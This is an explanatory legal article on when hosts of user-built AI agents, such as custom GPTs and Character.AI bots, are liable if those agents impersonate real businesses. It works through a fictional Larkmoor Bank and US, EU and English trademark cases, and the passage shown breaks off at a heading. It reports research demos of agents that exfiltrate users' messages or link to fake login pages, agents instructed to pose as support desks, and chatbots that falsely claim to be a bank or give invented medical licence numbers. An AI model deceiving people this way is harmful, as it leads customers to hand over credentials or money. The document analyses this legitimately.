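# Legal liability when hosted AI agents impersonate real businesses

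## What is an impersonating hosted agent, and who stands behind it?

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that holds conversations and can often also look things up, fill in forms or send data to other programs. Several companies let the public make agents without writing code and publish them from the company's servers. These are called *hosted agents*. Most are harmless study aids, recipe helpers or invented characters. *GPTracker* (2025), a measurement study of one large public directory, counted 2,051 misused agents of all kinds among 755,297. A few hosted agents pose as a real bank, shop or airline, and customers who are fooled may hand over passwords or money.

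The person who built the impostor is the obvious wrongdoer but is often hard to find, while the company whose servers ran it is easy to find. That company's liability for the deception depends on trademark law, Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act (which shields online services from much liability for what their users post), the EU's Digital Services Act, and consumer protection and payment rules. Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 and the EU adopted the Digital Services Act in 2022, both before ordinary users could build and share agents on today's scale. A further question is whether these rules give the company any reason to look for impostors before someone complains.

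### How a user builds and publishes an agent

The best-documented kind of hosted agent is the custom GPT, a tailored version of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, which OpenAI introduced in November 2023. According to OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs*, the builder either describes the agent to ChatGPT, which drafts it, or fills in a form. The form starts with a name, a short description and some sample questions, all of which other people will see. The name, description and logo make up the *listing*. The builder then writes instructions in ordinary prose about how the agent should behave, and the system applies them to every conversation. The builder can also upload up to 20 files for the agent to draw on, and can define "actions", which connect the agent to outside servers.

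An agent can do real damage through actions and links. In *GPT in Sheep's Clothing*, Antebi, Azulay and colleagues (2024) built a "Psychology" agent that invited people to talk about their troubles and used an action to copy their messages to an outside server. ChatGPT asked the user to permit the transfer, but the researchers expected few users to open the request and read its contents. Another of their agents, an IT helper, answered a question about logging in to the chat service Discord with a link to a fake login page. The team did not measure how many real users would fall for these demonstrations.

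The builder then chooses an audience. According to OpenAI's *Sharing and publishing GPTs*, a GPT can stay private, be shared with anyone who has the link, or appear in the GPT Store, OpenAI's public directory. To publish in the store, the builder may need a profile showing their name or a verified website, and OpenAI may first run an automatic policy check. People who arrive through a public link or the store can chat with the agent but cannot open its settings, so they cannot see its instructions. In January 2024, a builder could still stay anonymous by sharing a link, and Antebi and colleagues warned that users might mistake such an agent for one from the store because the two looked so alike. OpenAI could trace the builder through the credit card on the account if the card details were genuine.

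The parts of an agent therefore come from different hands, and the company treats each differently:

| Part | Who writes it | What the company does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, logo, description | The builder | Stores and displays them, often in its own directory |
| Instructions | The builder | Stores them and supplies them to the model in every conversation |
| Uploaded files | The builder, or whoever wrote the material the builder copied | Stores them and lets the model draw on them |
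| Outside tools | The builder or a third party | Sends requests to them; the tools mostly run elsewhere |
| Replies to the customer | No person; the model generates them | Runs the model and displays the result |

The last row is the legally awkward one because the company's own system composes the sentences that deceive the customer. An ordinary web-hosting firm that carries a fake bank site only stores pages that a fraudster wrote in full. Much of the argument about liability is over whose sentences the system's output is.

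OpenAI will soon retire custom GPTs. Its *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces* gives 11 December 2026 as the standard retirement date, and its *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* extends the change to all ChatGPT plans, though details may vary between them. By August 2026, personal accounts could no longer create or publish new custom GPTs, according to a help-page passage that a user copied into the forum post *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026). Google's equivalent, Gems, will follow from March 2027, according to Comms With AI's *Custom GPTs and Gems to Skills*.

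OpenAI's replacement for the custom GPT is the plugin, which *Plugins in ChatGPT* describes as a package of written instructions ("skills"), connected apps, or both, that the user installs. To list a plugin in the public directory, a developer must verify an identity, upload the package with its name and logo, prove control of the domain of any outside server, and pass a review, according to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*. These requirements go well beyond those for custom GPTs and will make anonymous fraud harder. But the developer's text still sits on OpenAI's systems and steers OpenAI's model, and OpenAI can even host the connected app. The legal problem therefore remains with plugins, and it also arises on other services such as Character.AI, which consist largely of characters that users have made.

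### The parties, and the case of Larkmoor Bank

An impersonating agent can involve five parties. The *builder* configures and publishes it. The *host* stores it, runs it and often lists it. The *model supplier* provides the language model. OpenAI is both host and model supplier, but a smaller host may rent a model from another company, which then handles the conversations but may not receive the listing. The *impersonated business* is the real firm whose name or identity the agent adopts without permission. The *deceived customer* may well have an account with both the business and the host, and has usually never heard of the builder.

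A fictional example will serve throughout. Larkmoor Bank has a support desk, and somebody's agent poses as it. The agent comes in three versions.

In the *listing version*, the builder publishes an agent called "Larkmoor Bank Support" with the bank's logo. The customer sees this false identity before the conversation starts, and the bank can find the listing by searching the directory.

In the *instructed version*, the listing reads "Banking Helper" and shows a plain blue icon, but the builder's instructions tell the model to introduce itself as Larkmoor's support desk and ask for the customer's card number. The resulting claim is *instructed output*, meaning the model words a claim that the builder ordered. The host stores those instructions on its servers. The bank cannot read them and will probably learn of the agent only from an angry customer.

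In the *unprompted version*, neither the listing nor the instructions involve impersonation. The builder wanted a general helper for money questions. A customer types that she cannot get into her Larkmoor account, and the model replies that she has reached the Larkmoor support team. This reply is *unprompted output* because nobody asked for it. The builder may never find out, and only the host or the model supplier can make such replies rarer across the whole service.

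Real impostors seem to mix the first two. Writing for the security firm Doppel in *Threat Intelligence Briefing*, Jawa (2025) reported that public custom GPTs were posing as support assistants for an airline and a cryptocurrency exchange. He described GPTs with brand-like names, such as "(Company Name) Support Agent", and instructions telling the model that it is that company's agent and should help users reset their accounts. Doppel sells protection against brand impersonation, so the report calls for some caution. Jawa also wrote that there was no confirmed case of a custom GPT itself sending a victim to a phishing site or delivering malware, so his report is better evidence that such agents exist than that they have cost anyone money.

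The closest recorded case to unprompted impersonation involves doctors. White (2026), in *multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors*, describes how a reporter for the news organisation Spotlight PA talked to medical characters on five companion-chatbot sites. Every one gave a false Pennsylvania medical licence number when the reporter prompted it. Some characters were ready-made, and the reporter created others by typing a description that would produce a doctor. Someone had therefore chosen the role, but the models very likely made up the licence numbers, so the same reply can contain both instructed and unprompted output.

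### What is not impersonation

Using a business's name is not wrong in itself. A shop that resells Larkmoor's card readers may publish an agent that helps people set them up, and the agent can hardly do that without naming Larkmoor. A critic may publish an obvious parody of a bank, and a volunteer may run an "Unofficial guide to Larkmoor accounts" whose first line denies any tie to the bank. An agent is an impostor, roughly, if an ordinary customer would take it for the bank or for someone acting on the bank's behalf, though trademark law refines that test. The agent's replies count as well as its listing, so if the volunteer's guide starts writing "we at Larkmoor", the disclaimer in the listing will not help much.

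Hosts' own rules can also exclude agents that don't impersonate anyone. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* forbid impersonation, but they also forbid plugins that mainly serve as unofficial connectors to another company's service, even if they are honestly labelled. In the forum thread *CustomGPT updates being flagged for policy violations*, a builder of custom GPTs quoted a warning that blocked public sharing because the agent might contain brand names or trademarks. The warning let authorised users verify their domain, but the volunteer and the parodist have no Larkmoor domain to verify. A host's removal of an agent is therefore weak evidence that the agent broke the law.

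### Five legal terms

*Direct liability* is liability for one's own unlawful act. The builder of the listing version bears it, and the host would too if a court treated the display of the logo, or the generated reply, as the host's own act. *Contributory liability* falls on someone who helps another person commit an unlawful act or knowingly allows it to continue. In that case the host would be liable for the builder's unlawful act, and the dispute would be about what the host knew and when.

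An *injunction* is a court order to do something or stop doing it, such as an order to take down the Larkmoor agent. *Damages* are money that a court awards to compensate for a loss. A host will usually fear damages far more than an injunction, since deleting one agent costs it almost nothing. An *exemption from liability* is a rule that protects someone who would otherwise be liable, usually on conditions such as prompt action after a complaint. It does not make the underlying conduct lawful, and it may block damages but still allow an injunction.

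### The disputes so far

In September 2025 the Walt Disney Company sent Character.AI a cease-and-desist letter, a formal demand that usually comes before a lawsuit, over the many chatbots on its service that posed as characters from Disney, Pixar, Marvel and Star Wars films. Axios obtained the letter, and its *Scoop* (2025) reports that Disney accused the company of infringing copyright and violating the Lanham Act, the main US trademark statute, and wrote that it would not let Character.AI "hijack its characters, damage its brands". In the passage closest to the Larkmoor problem, quoted in MLex's *Disney sends cease and desist letter to Character.AI* (2025), Disney complained that consumers would falsely believe it had licensed the characters and endorsed their use.

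A Character.AI spokesperson said that users create all the characters on the platform, that the company responds swiftly when rights holders request removal, and that it had removed the characters at issue. This approach relies on rights holders to complain first. OpenAI similarly has a form on its *Trademark disputes* page where trademark owners can report infringement. Axios interpreted Disney's campaign as a claim that platforms should find and remove such material themselves. The removal ended the immediate dispute without a court testing that claim.

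A month earlier, Reuters' *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* described dozens of chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp that used celebrities' names and likenesses. Users had built many with Meta's tool, but a Meta employee had built at least three, including two Taylor Swift "parodies". During several weeks of testing, the bots often insisted that they were the real people. Meta's rules prohibit "direct impersonation". Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the characters were acceptable as long as the company had labelled them parodies, but Reuters found some without the label. Meta deleted about a dozen of the bots shortly before the story appeared.

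Two points also apply to Larkmoor. First, the host can also be the builder. Users had interacted with that one employee's bots more than 10 million times, and Meta could not have attributed them to outsiders. Second, a parody label in the listing does little when the bot's replies contradict it. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, discussed the Meta bots under California's right of publicity, which protects a person's name and likeness against commercial use, but a bank has no such right and would rely mainly on trademark law.

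On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania filed the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) against the company behind Character.AI, seeking to restrain the unlawful practice of medicine. The state is suing the host itself, under a statute that allows an injunction without proof that any individual was harmed. This helps a medical board, but a bank has no licensing statute of this kind to invoke against someone who impersonates it.

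As of 6 December 2026, no court is known to have ruled on hosted agents that pose as a business. Existing decisions concern businesses' own chatbots. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, held a medical practice liable for misleading statements by its website chatbot and rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party. A 2024 Canadian decision had reached the same result. Those defendants had deployed the chatbots under their own names, so the reasoning does not apply to Larkmoor Bank, and it applies to the host only if a court regards the agent's replies as the host's own.

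An American ruling about advertisements, *Bouck v. Meta*, comes closer to that last step. The court let plaintiffs proceed on the theory that advertisements third parties generate with Meta's AI tools can be Meta's own creation. According to Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026), no court in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals region that includes California, had allowed such a claim before. The decision came on a motion to dismiss, as Katten points out, so the court took the plaintiffs' allegations as true and made no findings of fact. Other courts are free to disagree with it.

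## When does the host itself infringe the business's trademark?

Whether the host itself infringes depends on who uses the business's name, which is the trademark version of the argument over whose words an AI system produces. A trademark is a name, logo or other sign by which customers recognise whose goods or services they are getting. Anyone who uses it without permission in a way likely to confuse customers infringes it, even without knowledge or bad intent. If the host uses Larkmoor's name, it is directly liable even if none of its staff has heard of the agent. If only the builder uses the name, the bank must rely on contributory liability to hold the host liable.

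### What Larkmoor has to prove in the United States

The Lanham Act gives the bank two claims. Section 32 (15 U.S.C. 1114) protects registered marks, and Section 43(a) (15 U.S.C. 1125(a)) also protects unregistered ones. Section 43(a) also covers *false association*, which is using a name in a way likely to deceive people about whether one business is connected with or approved by another. For either claim, the bank must show that it owns a valid mark, that the defendant used the mark in commerce without consent in connection with goods or services, and that the use is likely to confuse customers.

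A bank should have little trouble showing that its trademark is valid, because registration is itself evidence of validity. Offering the agent for free does not help the defendant either. In *Bosley Medical v. Kremer* (2005), the Ninth Circuit protected a dissatisfied patient who had used a hair-restoration company's name in the address of a critical website, but he offered the public no competing service. A fake help desk offers the same service as the bank's own.

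Courts judge confusion by weighing factors that differ slightly between circuits. The Ninth Circuit uses eight, from *AMF v. Sleekcraft Boats* (1979): the strength of the mark, the closeness of the two sides' services, the similarity of the names, evidence of actual confusion, the marketing channels, the care customers take, the defendant's intent, and the chance that either side will expand into the other's market. In the listing version, nearly all of these favour the bank. The agent uses the bank's name and logo and offers help that the bank also offers, and its builder meant to deceive. A defendant could argue that people are careful with their money, but a customer locked out of her account is probably in a hurry.

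In *Network Automation v. Advanced Systems Concepts* (2011), the same court warned against applying the eight factors mechanically online and considered how the disputed ads were labelled on the screen. Hosts will cite this case because a directory page may name the agent's builder. I doubt that naming the builder would protect the host of an agent called "Larkmoor Bank Support". Customers know that banks outsource their help desks, so an unfamiliar name in small type does little to show them that the bank didn't authorise the agent.

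In the other two versions, the confusion arises during the conversation. The instructed agent has a neutral listing but deceives from its first message, before the customer has given her card number. The unprompted version is harder for the bank to prove. American courts ask whether an appreciable number of ordinary customers are likely to be confused, and one odd reply to one customer does not prove that. Larkmoor would need evidence that the model makes the claim repeatedly.

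### When naming the bank is lawful

A person may use a trademark to refer to its owner, which American lawyers call *nominative use*. The Ninth Circuit set out the test in *New Kids on the Block v. News America* (1992). Speakers must need the mark to readily identify what they are referring to, use no more of it than necessary, and do nothing to suggest the owner's sponsorship or endorsement.

*Toyota v. Tabari* (2010) concerned car brokers with web addresses such as buy-a-lexus.com. The Ninth Circuit held that these three questions replace the eight confusion factors when the use is nominative, and that the trademark owner bears the burden of proof. The court distinguished addresses that merely contain a brand from addresses that identify the site as the brand itself or its official site. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, weighs the nominative questions alongside its ordinary confusion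 factors.

The shop whose agent helps people set up Larkmoor card readers passes the test if it uses the plain name and leaves out the logo. The volunteer's unofficial guide passes too, until it starts to write "we at Larkmoor". The doctrine also protects the host when its model explains in the third person how Larkmoor accounts work. It cannot protect any of the three impostors, because claiming to be the bank fails the requirement about sponsorship.

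### Who uses the mark: two American cases

In *Rescuecom v. Google* (2009), Google had sold the name of Rescuecom, a computer repair company, as a search advertising keyword, so that rivals' advertisements appeared when people searched for it. One of Google's tools also recommended the name to advertisers. The trial court dismissed the case because it found that Google had not used the mark in commerce. The Second Circuit disagreed because Google had displayed, offered and sold the mark to its own customers. It distinguished an earlier case about pop-up advertisements, *1-800 Contacts v. WhenU* (2005), in which the advertising company had neither sold the plaintiff's mark nor shown it to advertisers. The court did not decide whether searchers were likely to be confused.

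*Rescuecom* therefore helps Larkmoor most where the host promotes the name on its own initiative. The host does this, much as Google did, if its search box suggests "Larkmoor Bank Support" when a user types "Lark", or if its staff place the agent on a featured shelf. The analogy is weaker if the host merely stores a listing and shows it when asked.

The Sixth Circuit's *The Ohio State Univ. v. Redbubble, Inc.* (2021) is closer to the case of generated text. Redbubble runs a website where some 600,000 independent artists had uploaded images. When a customer orders a shirt with one of the images, Redbubble arranges for outside firms to make and ship it. Redbubble never owns or handles the shirt, but the packaging bears its logo, its tags often come with the goods, and it deals with returns. Some artists had uploaded Ohio State University's trademarks. The university complained and sent photographs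 of nine items. Redbubble asked for web addresses or other identifying information, and the items stayed on sale.

The trial court ruled for Redbubble because it considered the company merely an intermediary between buyers, sellers and manufacturers. The appeal court reversed, placing companies on a spectrum from shops and manufacturers that infringe directly to marketplaces such as eBay, which "facilitate sales for independent vendors". The court considered it a key distinction how far a company presents itself as the seller or identifies the goods as its own. Redbubble referred to "Redbubble garments", and its products did not exist until a customer ordered them through the site. The court also considered Redbubble's control over manufacturing, quality and delivery relevant.

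Like Redbubble's shirts, an agent's messages are made on demand. The sentence "You have reached Larkmoor support" does not exist until a customer types something. The host then generates it on its own machines, whereas Redbubble left the printing to other firms. The host also chooses or trains the model, sets rules that override the builder's, and often displays the conversation inside a product with its own brand. The host's control therefore looks more like a printer's than eBay's.

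The comparison is less favourable to Larkmoor on presentation. A host that labels each agent with its builder's name does what marketplaces do, and the deceived customer thinks the bank is speaking, not the host. Larkmoor could reply that buyers of unlicensed university shirts make a similar mistake, and that a bank's name inside a well-known chatbot suggests a partnership between the two companies. I think this reply is good, but no court has tested it in a case about an AI agent.

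The ruling is also a limited precedent. The judges sent the case back without finding Redbubble liable, because the record lacked facts about its contracts with manufacturers and its part in selecting and printing the designs. deWolf Paine (2021) likewise described the degree of control as a matter for further review, writing for the International Trademark Association, which had urged the court to adopt the broader reading of "use". The decision binds only federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee.

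### The limit for innocent publishers

Even a direct infringer may not owe damages. Under 15 U.S.C. 1114(2), if someone only prints infringing matter for others and does so innocently, the trademark owner's only remedy is an injunction against future printing. Likewise, if an innocent publisher runs infringing paid advertising in a periodical or electronic communication, the owner can only get an injunction against future publication.

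The statute does not define "innocent." In *Gucci America v. Hall & Associates* (2001), a federal court in New York read the word to exclude a publisher that knows of the infringement or recklessly disregards it. In *Hendrickson v. eBay* (2001), a federal court in California applied the limit to sellers' listings and treated eBay as innocent because it had not known of the infringement before the lawsuit.

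Larkmoor's host may struggle to use this rule, because it covers *paid advertising matter*. A free directory listing does not clearly qualify, and a chatbot's reply is even less likely to. A host that charges builders to promote their agents may therefore be better protected than one that lists them for free. Without the rule's protection, an unaware host could owe damages and even its profits. The Supreme Court held in *Romag v. Fossil* (2020) that a court can award profits without willful infringement, although the defendant's state of mind remains highly important. But the profits from one fake agent are likely to be tiny.

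### The European test: a link between operator and sign

The owner of an EU trademark doesn't have to prove confusion to stop others from using an identical sign for identical services. The owner can also stop the use of a similar sign if confusion is likely. In both cases, the defendant must have used the sign in the course of trade.

In *Google France* (C-236/08, 2010), the EU's Court of Justice considered nearly the same facts as in *Rescuecom* but reached the opposite conclusion on whether Google had used the trademark. Advertisers had bought Louis Vuitton's name as a keyword to sell imitations. The court held that the advertisers used the sign but Google did not, because a company does not use a sign in its own commercial communication merely by creating the technical conditions for someone else's use and being paid for it. The court later reached the same conclusion about sellers' offers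 on eBay and, in *Coty v Amazon* (2020), about Amazon's storage of infringing perfume for a seller.

In *Louboutin v Amazon* (C-148/21 and C-184/21, 2022), other sellers had offered red-soled shoes on Amazon's site, which also sells Amazon's own stock. The EU Court of Justice held that the site's operator may itself be using the sign if a reasonably well-informed and observant user would see a link between the sign and the operator's services, in particular if the user may think the operator is selling the goods in its own name and on its own account. Circumstances that support finding such a link include the operator presenting all offers in a uniform style, putting its own logo on them as a distributor, and storing and shipping the sellers' goods. The court left national courts to apply the test.

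Many agent services share these features. The host may show its own assistants beside users' agents in the same layout, under its own logo, and running the model involves it far more deeply than shipping a parcel would. The impression that the court described is harder to show, because somebody who opens "Larkmoor Bank Support" will usually think that the bank provides it, perhaps through the host, not that the host offers banking support on its own account. Larkmoor would have to argue that an apparent partnership is enough of a link. The court's words "in particular" leave room for that argument, but the court hasn't decided the point.

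### Getty Images v Stability AI

Only one of these cases, the English High Court's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (4 November 2025), concerns the output of a generative model. The model, Stable Diffusion, makes images from written prompts. Some of its images bore distorted copies of the watermarks that Getty puts on photographs on its Getty Images and iStock websites. Stability argued that the person who typed the prompt was responsible.

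Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that Stability used the sign, mainly because it had control. It had trained the models, or taken responsibility for releasing them, and could have filtered watermarked pictures out of the training data. An expert witness accepted that users control what they ask for but said they do not fully control what comes out. Both sides agreed that nobody wants a watermark on a picture, which made it hard to argue that users had chosen it. The judge distinguished *Google France*, *Coty* and the eBay case because Stability did more than create technical conditions for someone else's use. Terms of service that made users responsible for their images did not change her conclusion, because Stability still had control in fact.

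She also found that Stability had more control when people used the model through its website or programming interface than when they downloaded it. On its own servers, it filtered prompts and images. Hosted agents also run on the host's servers, so the same evidence of control would exist against a host. Dropping its filters would do little to help a host, because the judge also counted Stability's failure to filter its training data against it.

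On confusion, the judge relied partly on posts by users and on an October 2022 email from a customer who had seen iStock watermarks and asked how Stable Diffusion licensed material from Getty. Technically minded users would not think that Getty had made a watermarked picture, but a significant proportion would think that it had licensed its photographs for training. This supports Larkmoor's partnership argument, at least in England.

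The judge called her finding "extremely limited in scope". It rested on three example images from early versions of the model. She refused to rely on an image that Getty had obtained in an experiment with a verbatim prompt, because there was no evidence that real users typed such prompts. She accepted another made with the words "vector art", which users did type. She dismissed the trademark claims over two later models because no evidence showed that anyone in the UK had generated a watermark with them. A bank that wants to sue over generated replies should therefore collect its customers' own conversations, since replies that its lawyers elicit from the agent may carry little weight.

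The judge also suggested that a user who deliberately seeks a sign may be perceived as responsible for it. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) thought it unclear whether Stability would still have counted as using Getty's mark if a user had specifically asked for it.

On 16 December 2025 the judge in the High Court case *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025) refused Stability permission to appeal the trademark findings. She said the appeal largely attacked her findings of fact and had no real prospect of success. By then Stability had retired all the models concerned. IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* pointed out that Stability could still ask the Court of Appeal directly. The judge did give Getty permission to appeal on copyright, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported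 in 2026 that this appeal was about to reach the Court of Appeal.

### Results for the three Larkmoor agents

In the **listing version**, the builder plainly infringes, and the host probably does not infringe directly. The builder wrote the name and uploaded the logo, and the host does what eBay and Google did when it displays them. *Getty* adds little, because no model composed the listing. The answer could change if the host recommends the agent, places it among its own products without a clear label, or presents it as an official service. Larkmoor could then cite *Rescuecom* and *Redbubble* in the United States and *Louboutin* in the EU. English courts may take *Louboutin* into account but need not follow it, because the Court of Justice decided it after Brexit.

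A court could decide the **instructed version** for or against the host. The host's model composes the false claim, as Stability's model drew the watermark, but here the builder asked for it. In *Getty* the person who typed the prompt also saw the result, whereas here an unsuspecting customer reads the reply. If a court asks who controlled the appearance of the name, the builder's instructions count heavily in the host's favour. If it asks how the matter looks to the customer, the host's position is weaker, because she did not ask for the impersonation and has no reason to think herself responsible for it. Two parties can use a mark at once, so a finding against the builder would not clear the host. I would put the host's risk somewhat higher in England than in the United States, where *Redbubble* puts more weight on whether the company presents the product as its own.

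The host is most exposed in the **unprompted version**. The builder ordered nothing and the customer asked only for help, so, as with the watermarks, only the companies behind the model had any real control over the claim. If the host rents its model, the supplier that trained it could also be the infringer. *Google France* is a weaker defence here because no advertiser or seller chose the sign. To hold the host liable, an American court would have to go somewhat beyond *Redbubble*, where an artist had supplied the infringing image, but there would be no independent vendor to blame.

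In this version, Larkmoor's problem is proving its claim. The replies appear in private conversations and vary from one customer to the next, so the bank may never see enough of them to show likely confusion on any scale.

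## When is the host liable for a builder's trademark infringement?

Larkmoor can claim contributory infringement against the host only if the builder infringed, as in the listing and instructed versions. In the unprompted version the builder never used the bank's name, so the bank has only its direct claim against the host.

The Lanham Act contains no rule on helping others infringe, so American judges borrowed one from tort law, the law of civil wrongs. Under that rule, a host that ignores a specific complaint about a fake bank will probably be liable. In March 2026 the Supreme Court adopted a much narrower rule for copyright, under which the same host would probably not be liable. Lawyers now disagree about whether trademark law should adopt the narrower rule too.

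### The test from Inwood v. Ives

The trademark rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Inwood Laboratories, Inc. v. Ives Laboratories, Inc.* (1982). Ives sold a drug under a registered trademark, and rival manufacturers sold generic versions that looked the same. Ives complained that pharmacists were passing off the generics as Ives's drug and wanted the manufacturers held liable. The Court said a supplier can be liable if it intentionally induces another to infringe (the *inducement branch*) or if it keeps supplying "one whom it knows or has reason to know" is infringing (the *knowledge branch*).

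Both grounds come from older cases, which David Bernstein and four colleagues at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton discuss in The Trademark Reporter (2026). In 1924, the Supreme Court held a drug company liable because its salesman had induced druggists to dispense its Quin-Coco when prescriptions called for a rival's Coco-Quinine. In 1946, a judge refused to hold a cola maker liable for bars that served its drink to customers who ordered Coca-Cola. The judge reasoned that a supplier is liable only if it knows that the buyer will commit the wrong, or can reasonably be expected to commit it.

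Few hosts will fall under the inducement branch, since their rules generally forbid impersonation. Inducement would require something like an advertisement recommending the service for posing as well-known companies, or an employee telling a builder how to get a rejected impostor agent through review. Larkmoor will therefore rely on the knowledge branch.

*Inwood* concerned products, but a host supplies a service. In *Lockheed Martin v. Network Solutions* (1999), a case about a domain name registrar, the Ninth Circuit extended the test to services whose provider directly controls and monitors the means of infringement. A host that stores the builder's instructions and feeds them to its own model in every conversation should meet that condition easily. Vicarious liability, a separate doctrine, will rarely help the bank, because in trademark law it requires something close to a partnership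 between the host and the builder.

### Tiffany v. eBay: general knowledge is not enough

The leading case on online services is the Second Circuit's *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010). The jeweller Tiffany bought samples of "Tiffany" silver on eBay in 2004 and 2005 and judged about three quarters of them counterfeit. The trial judge thought the sampling flawed, but he still found that a significant portion of the "Tiffany" silver on the site was fake and that eBay knew in general terms about the problem. eBay also profited from the counterfeit sales. Between April 2000 and June 2004, it earned $4.1 million from completed jewellery and watch listings with "Tiffany" in the title.

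eBay had done a good deal against counterfeits. It spent up to $20 million a year on trust and safety, and more than 200 of its employees worked only on infringement. Its "fraud engine" searched listings automatically and used about 90 keywords specific to Tiffany. Sellers who tried to list a Tiffany item saw a warning. By late 2006 eBay was also holding back some brand-name listings for 6 to 12 hours so that the brand owners could look at them before buyers did.

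Brand owners could use a form to report listings. eBay removed reported listings within 24 hours, usually within 12, and never refused a request from Tiffany. It suspended hundreds of thousands of sellers a year, generally after a third offence, but immediately if a seller seemed to have joined only to sell fakes.

Tiffany argued that eBay had so much evidence of counterfeiting that it had to act against the problem as a whole, including listings nobody had reported. The appeal court disagreed, relying on the wording of *Inwood*, which refers to "one whom" the supplier knows to be infringing. It also relied on a remark in *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the Supreme Court's copyright case on video recorders, that the trademark test concerns "identified individuals". eBay could therefore be liable only if it had some current knowledge of which particular listings were infringing or would infringe.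 Tiffany's letters and test purchases had not identified particular sellers. In the letters, Tiffany had told eBay to presume that anyone offering five or more Tiffany items was a counterfeiter, and the court found no factual basis for that.

A fake agent is easier to recognise than fake jewellery. eBay never saw the goods, telling a fake bracelet from a real one often takes an expert with the bracelet in hand, and real second-hand Tiffany silver was on sale beside the fakes. A host holds an agent's complete listing and instructions, and bank help desks are not resold second-hand. If neither Larkmoor nor its contractor published "Larkmoor Bank Support", the agent is almost certainly an impostor. It is therefore easier to prove that a host's employee who looked at the agent knew it was an impostor. But under *Tiffany* the bank must still prove that somebody looked, or had reason to.

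eBay did not win on everything. The court sent back a claim that its advertisements for Tiffany goods misled buyers by implying that all of them were genuine. A host that advertised "official support from the brands you love" while impostors sat in its directory would run the same risk, whatever it knew about each agent.

### What counts as specific knowledge

In *Y.Y.G.M. SA v. Redbubble, Inc.* (2023), the Ninth Circuit adopted the same rule for the western states, where many AI companies have their headquarters. Redbubble is the print-on-demand company from the Ohio State case, but this dispute was over what it knew. The clothing company Brandy Melville reported infringing products to Redbubble in 2018. Redbubble removed them and asked to be told of any others, and Brandy Melville sent a second notice the next day. Brandy Melville sued a year later, and a jury found Redbubble liable for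 contributory infringement.

The appeal court told the trial judge to reconsider the verdict. It held that a platform must know of specific infringers or specific instances of infringement to be liable, and that it has no duty to search for infringement until it has that knowledge. Knowing in general that its users infringe the plaintiff's trademarks is not enough.

Earlier rulings that the court discussed show how precise a complaint must be. In *Luvdarts v. AT&T Mobility* (2013), a copyright case, the owner had sent 150-page lists of its titles without saying who had infringed which title or when, so the lists gave the defendant no specific knowledge of infringement. In *Rosetta Stone v. Google* (2012), there was enough evidence for a trial because the language-software company had reported over 200 fraudulent advertisements, recording the date, text and web domain of each, and Google had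 apparently let the same advertisers go on using Rosetta Stone's name.

*1-800 Contacts v. Lens.com* (2013) may help Larkmoor most with the instructed version. Lens.com knew that one of its advertising affiliates was using a competitor's trademark, but not which one. The Tenth Circuit held that a jury could still find Lens.com liable, because one email to all affiliates would have stopped the practice without disrupting any lawful business.

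Suppose a customer sends the bank a screenshot in which an agent called "Banking Helper" claims to be Larkmoor's support desk. The directory contains forty agents with that name, and the bank cannot tell which one it was. The host can search the stored instructions for "Larkmoor" and remove any agent told to pose as the bank without harming honest builders. By the Tenth Circuit's reasoning, the screenshot should therefore be enough notice. The Ninth Circuit cited that reasoning with approval and said that knowledge of a specific instance is enough, so a court in California might well agree.

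### Flea markets, landlords and willful blindness

Owners of physical premises have fared worse than website operators. In *Fonovisa v. Cherry Auction* (1996), the Ninth Circuit allowed a claim against a flea market operator who allegedly disregarded blatant counterfeiting by vendors. In *Luxottica v. Airport Mini Mall* (2019), the eyewear company Luxottica had warned the defendants that subtenants at their mall might be selling fakes, but had not named any. The Eleventh Circuit held that a jury could reasonably expect the defendants to take a quick look at the mall's 130 booths.

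The best-known landlord case is *Omega v. 375 Canal* (2021). A jury ordered the owner of a Manhattan building to pay the watchmaker Omega $1.1 million over the sale of a single $80 counterfeit watch, reports *The Swatch Group and Omega SA Secure Victory at the Second Circuit* (2021), by Omega's law firm, WilmerHale. The landlord argued on appeal that the jury should have had to find that the landlord kept leasing space to a specific vendor it knew, or should have known, was a counterfeiter. Fordham IPLJ's *Omega SA v. 375 Canal, LLC* (2021) explains that the Second Circuit rejected this argument because *Tiffany* itself allows willful blindness to substitute for actual knowledge.

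The Supreme Court defined willful blindness for patent cases in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Carelessness and recklessness are not enough. In trademark law, the Second Circuit wrote in *Tiffany* that a service with reason to suspect infringement may not protect itself "by looking the other way".

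Litigants, courts and commentators disagree about how far these cases conflict. Brandy Melville (2024) argued in a petition to the Supreme Court that the Redbubble ruling contradicted the Second and Tenth Circuits. The Trademark Reporter commentary also describes an unresolved split, with a growing number of courts accepting general knowledge of widespread infringement if the defendant took no reasonable steps. The Ninth Circuit saw no conflict and quoted *Omega*'s statement that "there is no inherent duty to look for infringement".

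*Omega* is consistent with *Tiffany*, because the landlord lost for avoiding the facts. *Luxottica* is harder to reconcile with *Tiffany*. The mall's owners knew little more than eBay did, and the main difference was that 130 booths are much easier to check than 100 million listings. On that reasoning, a host has a weak defense, because searching its own directory for a bank's name takes less effort than walking through a mall.

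The Ninth Circuit's version of willful blindness also adds little, because it requires a platform to already know of a specific instance and so mostly covers defendants who have actual knowledge anyway. The Second Circuit's version is broader. A host in New York that suspects impersonation of Larkmoor and tells its staff not to search for the name is at real risk of liability, even if nobody has sent it a link to the impersonating agent.

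### Cox v. Sony: a narrower rule for copyright

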